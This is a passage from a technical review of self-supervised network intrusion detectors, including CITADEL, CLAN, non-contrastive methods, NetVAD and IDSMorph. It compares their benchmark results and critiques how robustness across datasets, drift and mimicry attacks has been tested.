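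Averaged over the clusters seen so far, CITADEL's PR-AUC was about 0.70, while Local Outlier Factor alone, with a memory of old samples but no neural network, reached 0.74. CITADEL retained what it had learned better. Its score on earlier clusters rose by 0.21 on average as it learned later ones, while that of Local Outlier Factor fell by 0.21. Li and colleagues report an improvement of up to 72.9% over another continually updated detector, but this is the difference between two such changes (+0.245 and −0.484) and does not mean that CITADEL caught 72.9% more attacks.

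"Forward transfer", the score on clusters the model had not yet trained on, averaged 0.70. Those clusters came from the same dataset as the training clusters, so this is not evidence of how the model would perform on another network.

The GraphIDS paper tested CITADEL's detector without the updates, under its earlier name, SAFE. It reports that SAFE's original code calculated the F1 score for normal traffic, which can hide missed attacks. When the paper instead averaged the F1 scores for normal and attack traffic, SAFE scored 0.466 and 0.468 on the two versions of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.465 and 0.468.

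### Learning by comparison

Contrastive methods train a network to give similar vectors to matched inputs and different vectors to unmatched ones, without reconstructing the inputs. A matched pair is usually two altered versions of the same flow, and all other flows count as unmatched.

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs*, reverse this. Their method, CLAN, pulls all normal flows together and pushes altered flows away. To alter a flow, the software replaces some of its features with random values. The loss for a normal flow a is, apart from a constant factor,

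loss(a) = sum of d(a, b) over other normal flows b + sum of max(0, m − d(a, c)) over altered flows c

Here d is the distance between two vectors and m is a margin. If m is 1, an altered flow at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the loss, and one at a distance of 1.2 adds nothing. The detector scores a new flow by the distance from its vector to the average vector of the normal training flows.

This gives the network a substitute for attacks to train on, which an autoencoder lacks. It should help most against attacks that break the relationships between features, as random replacement usually does. An attack that imitates normal traffic keeps those relationships intact, so the altered flows are poor training examples for detecting it.

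On Lycos2017, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, CLAN's AUC averaged 0.959 over 13 kinds of attack, compared with 0.833 for an autoencoder and 0.927 for the best other anomaly detector. Scores varied widely between attacks. On one slow denial-of-service attack, the autoencoder reached 0.963 and CLAN 0.992, while seven other self-supervised methods scored only 0.51 to 0.63.

Wilkie and colleagues split this one dataset at random and tuned the models with labelled attacks. They also tuned the size of CLAN's network but kept the other detectors' published designs, which may have widened the gap.

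### Ninety combinations against a plain autoencoder

Non-contrastive methods train only on matched pairs. A network could match every pair by giving all flows the same vector, a collapse that GraphIDS also risks, so each method includes a safeguard. BYOL and SimSiam treat the two versions of a flow differently during training. Barlow Twins, VICReg and W-MSE use training objectives that keep the numbers in a vector from all carrying the same information.

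Fard, Schalau and Wunder (2025), in *An Investigation into the Performance of Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Methods*, combined these five methods with three kinds of network and six ways of altering flows, for 90 combinations. The alterations included adding noise, setting features to zero and swapping in values from other flows. The anomaly score was again the distance from the centre of the normal vectors. They tested on UNSW-NB15 and on 5G-NIDD, a dataset with normal traffic from real mobile devices. The table gives the results of each method's best combination.

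| Detector | UNSW-NB15: AUC | UNSW-NB15: F1 | 5G-NIDD: AUC | 5G-NIDD: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| VICReg | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.908 | 0.946 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.764 | 0.795 | 0.925 | 0.912 |
| SimSiam | 0.762 | 0.791 | 0.724 | 0.858 |
| W-MSE | 0.756 | 0.784 | 0.756 | 0.863 |
| BYOL | 0.704 | 0.747 | 0.775 | 0.888 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.656 | 0.708 | 0.865 | 0.915 |

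The plain autoencoder performed best on all four measures, but its lead over the best newer method was smaller than the variation between runs. Fard and colleagues tuned it as carefully as the other methods, and they warn that earlier studies often don't report how much they tuned their baselines.

Wilkie and colleagues found the opposite order on Lycos2017, where SimSiam averaged 0.907 and the autoencoder 0.833. Differences in datasets or tuning may explain the disagreement. Neither study supports a general ranking of the two approaches.

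The F1 scores in the table overstate how well the detectors work. When the alteration shuffled the positions of a flow's features, BYOL had an F1 score of 0.65 on UNSW-NB15 but an AUC of 0.52, barely above chance. Shuffling can put a byte count where the duration should be, so the altered flow no longer resembles traffic. Fard and colleagues acknowledge that none of the alterations was designed for network traffic and that they can produce impossible flows.

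### Models pretrained on other traffic

A pretrained model learns from a large collection of traffic before researchers reuse it for a narrower task. In principle this could help it transfer to a new network, because it has already been trained on traffic from more than one.

In *NetVAD*, Fürst, Levi and Steindl (2026) train a variational autoencoder to reconstruct the representations of normal flows produced by netFound, a pretrained traffic model with about 781 million parameters. They leave netFound unchanged. A variational autoencoder compresses each input to a range of values instead of a single point. The anomaly score is still reconstruction error. Like Verkerken and colleagues, they exclude addresses, ports and timestamps.

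At a false positive rate of 5%, NetVAD caught 96% of the attacks in ToN-IoT but only 54% of those in IoT-23. In IoT-23, it found 99.5% of the traffic from one botnet but only 3.4% of the port scans. Each of those scans consisted of a single packet, and Fürst and colleagues explain that NetVAD reconstructs such simple flows easily. They suggest that the detector should look at groups of flows instead. Blurred photographs exposed the same weakness in image models, and it persists in NetVAD, which has about 0.8 billion parameters.

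Pretraining appeared to matter a great deal. Without it, the average F1 score across attack types in ToN-IoT fell from 0.959 to 0.190. But an isolation forest on the raw features scored 0.889, so the version without pretraining was an unusually weak baseline. Fürst and colleagues used 2,000 labelled attacks to set the threshold, and trained and tested on each dataset separately.

*PLUME* (2026) describes a model pretrained on healthy Wi-Fi traffic. It scores a recording by the probability it assigns to each piece, much as the masked language model in the Kyoto study did. Its AUC was at least 0.99 on five types of connection failure, such as a wrong password. These failures broke the usual exchange of messages, but an attacker can follow the protocol correctly.

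### Which failures researchers have tested

The 2026 survey *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* lists robustness across datasets as an open problem for self-supervised graph detectors. The table shows that the gap is wider than this.

| Detector | What the score measures | Benign drift | Mimicry | Another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphIDS | Reconstruction error of the flow's vector | No | No | No |
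| CITADEL | How isolated the compressed flow is | Artificial only | No | No |
| CLAN | Distance from the normal centre | No | No | No |
| Five non-contrastive methods | Distance from the normal centre | No | No | No |
| NetVAD | Reconstruction error of a pretrained representation | No | No | No |
| Five graph detectors and GIDS-Lite | Varies | Later traffic, without isolating drift | Informed attacker, for four of the six | No |
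| IDSMorph | Distance from the main group of similar traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If researchers train a new model for each dataset, their results show at most that the design works on more than one dataset, not that a trained model transfers between them. The masked language model in the Kyoto study was tested on real drift and failed, so masking alone does not protect against drift.

IDSMorph is the exception in the table. Its neural networks learn from a large amount of unlabelled traffic, partly by reconstructing the sizes, timing and directions of packets. They stay fixed after installation, and the software updates only its groups of similar local traffic for each service.

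Fu, Sun and colleagues report that moving IDSMorph to another network lowered its F1 score by at most 0.12 points, while older detectors lost 55 points on average. Over time, it lost about one point, while older detectors lost 33 even with periodic retraining. In a month-long trial on a real test network, where a separate team chose when and how to attack, its F1 score was 0.9999. The score stayed above 0.99 when the researchers added background traffic from an internet backbone.

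These are the broadest tests of any detector in the table, but they do not show that a model trained on one network can be used unchanged on another, because IDSMorph learns what is normal from the new network's own unlabeled traffic. If the older detectors kept their old thresholds, a few minutes of recalibration could have reduced their loss in performance. Removing the local groups lowered IDSMorph's score by 21 points, more than removing any other part, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from learning locally. The method also assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the devices on the network.
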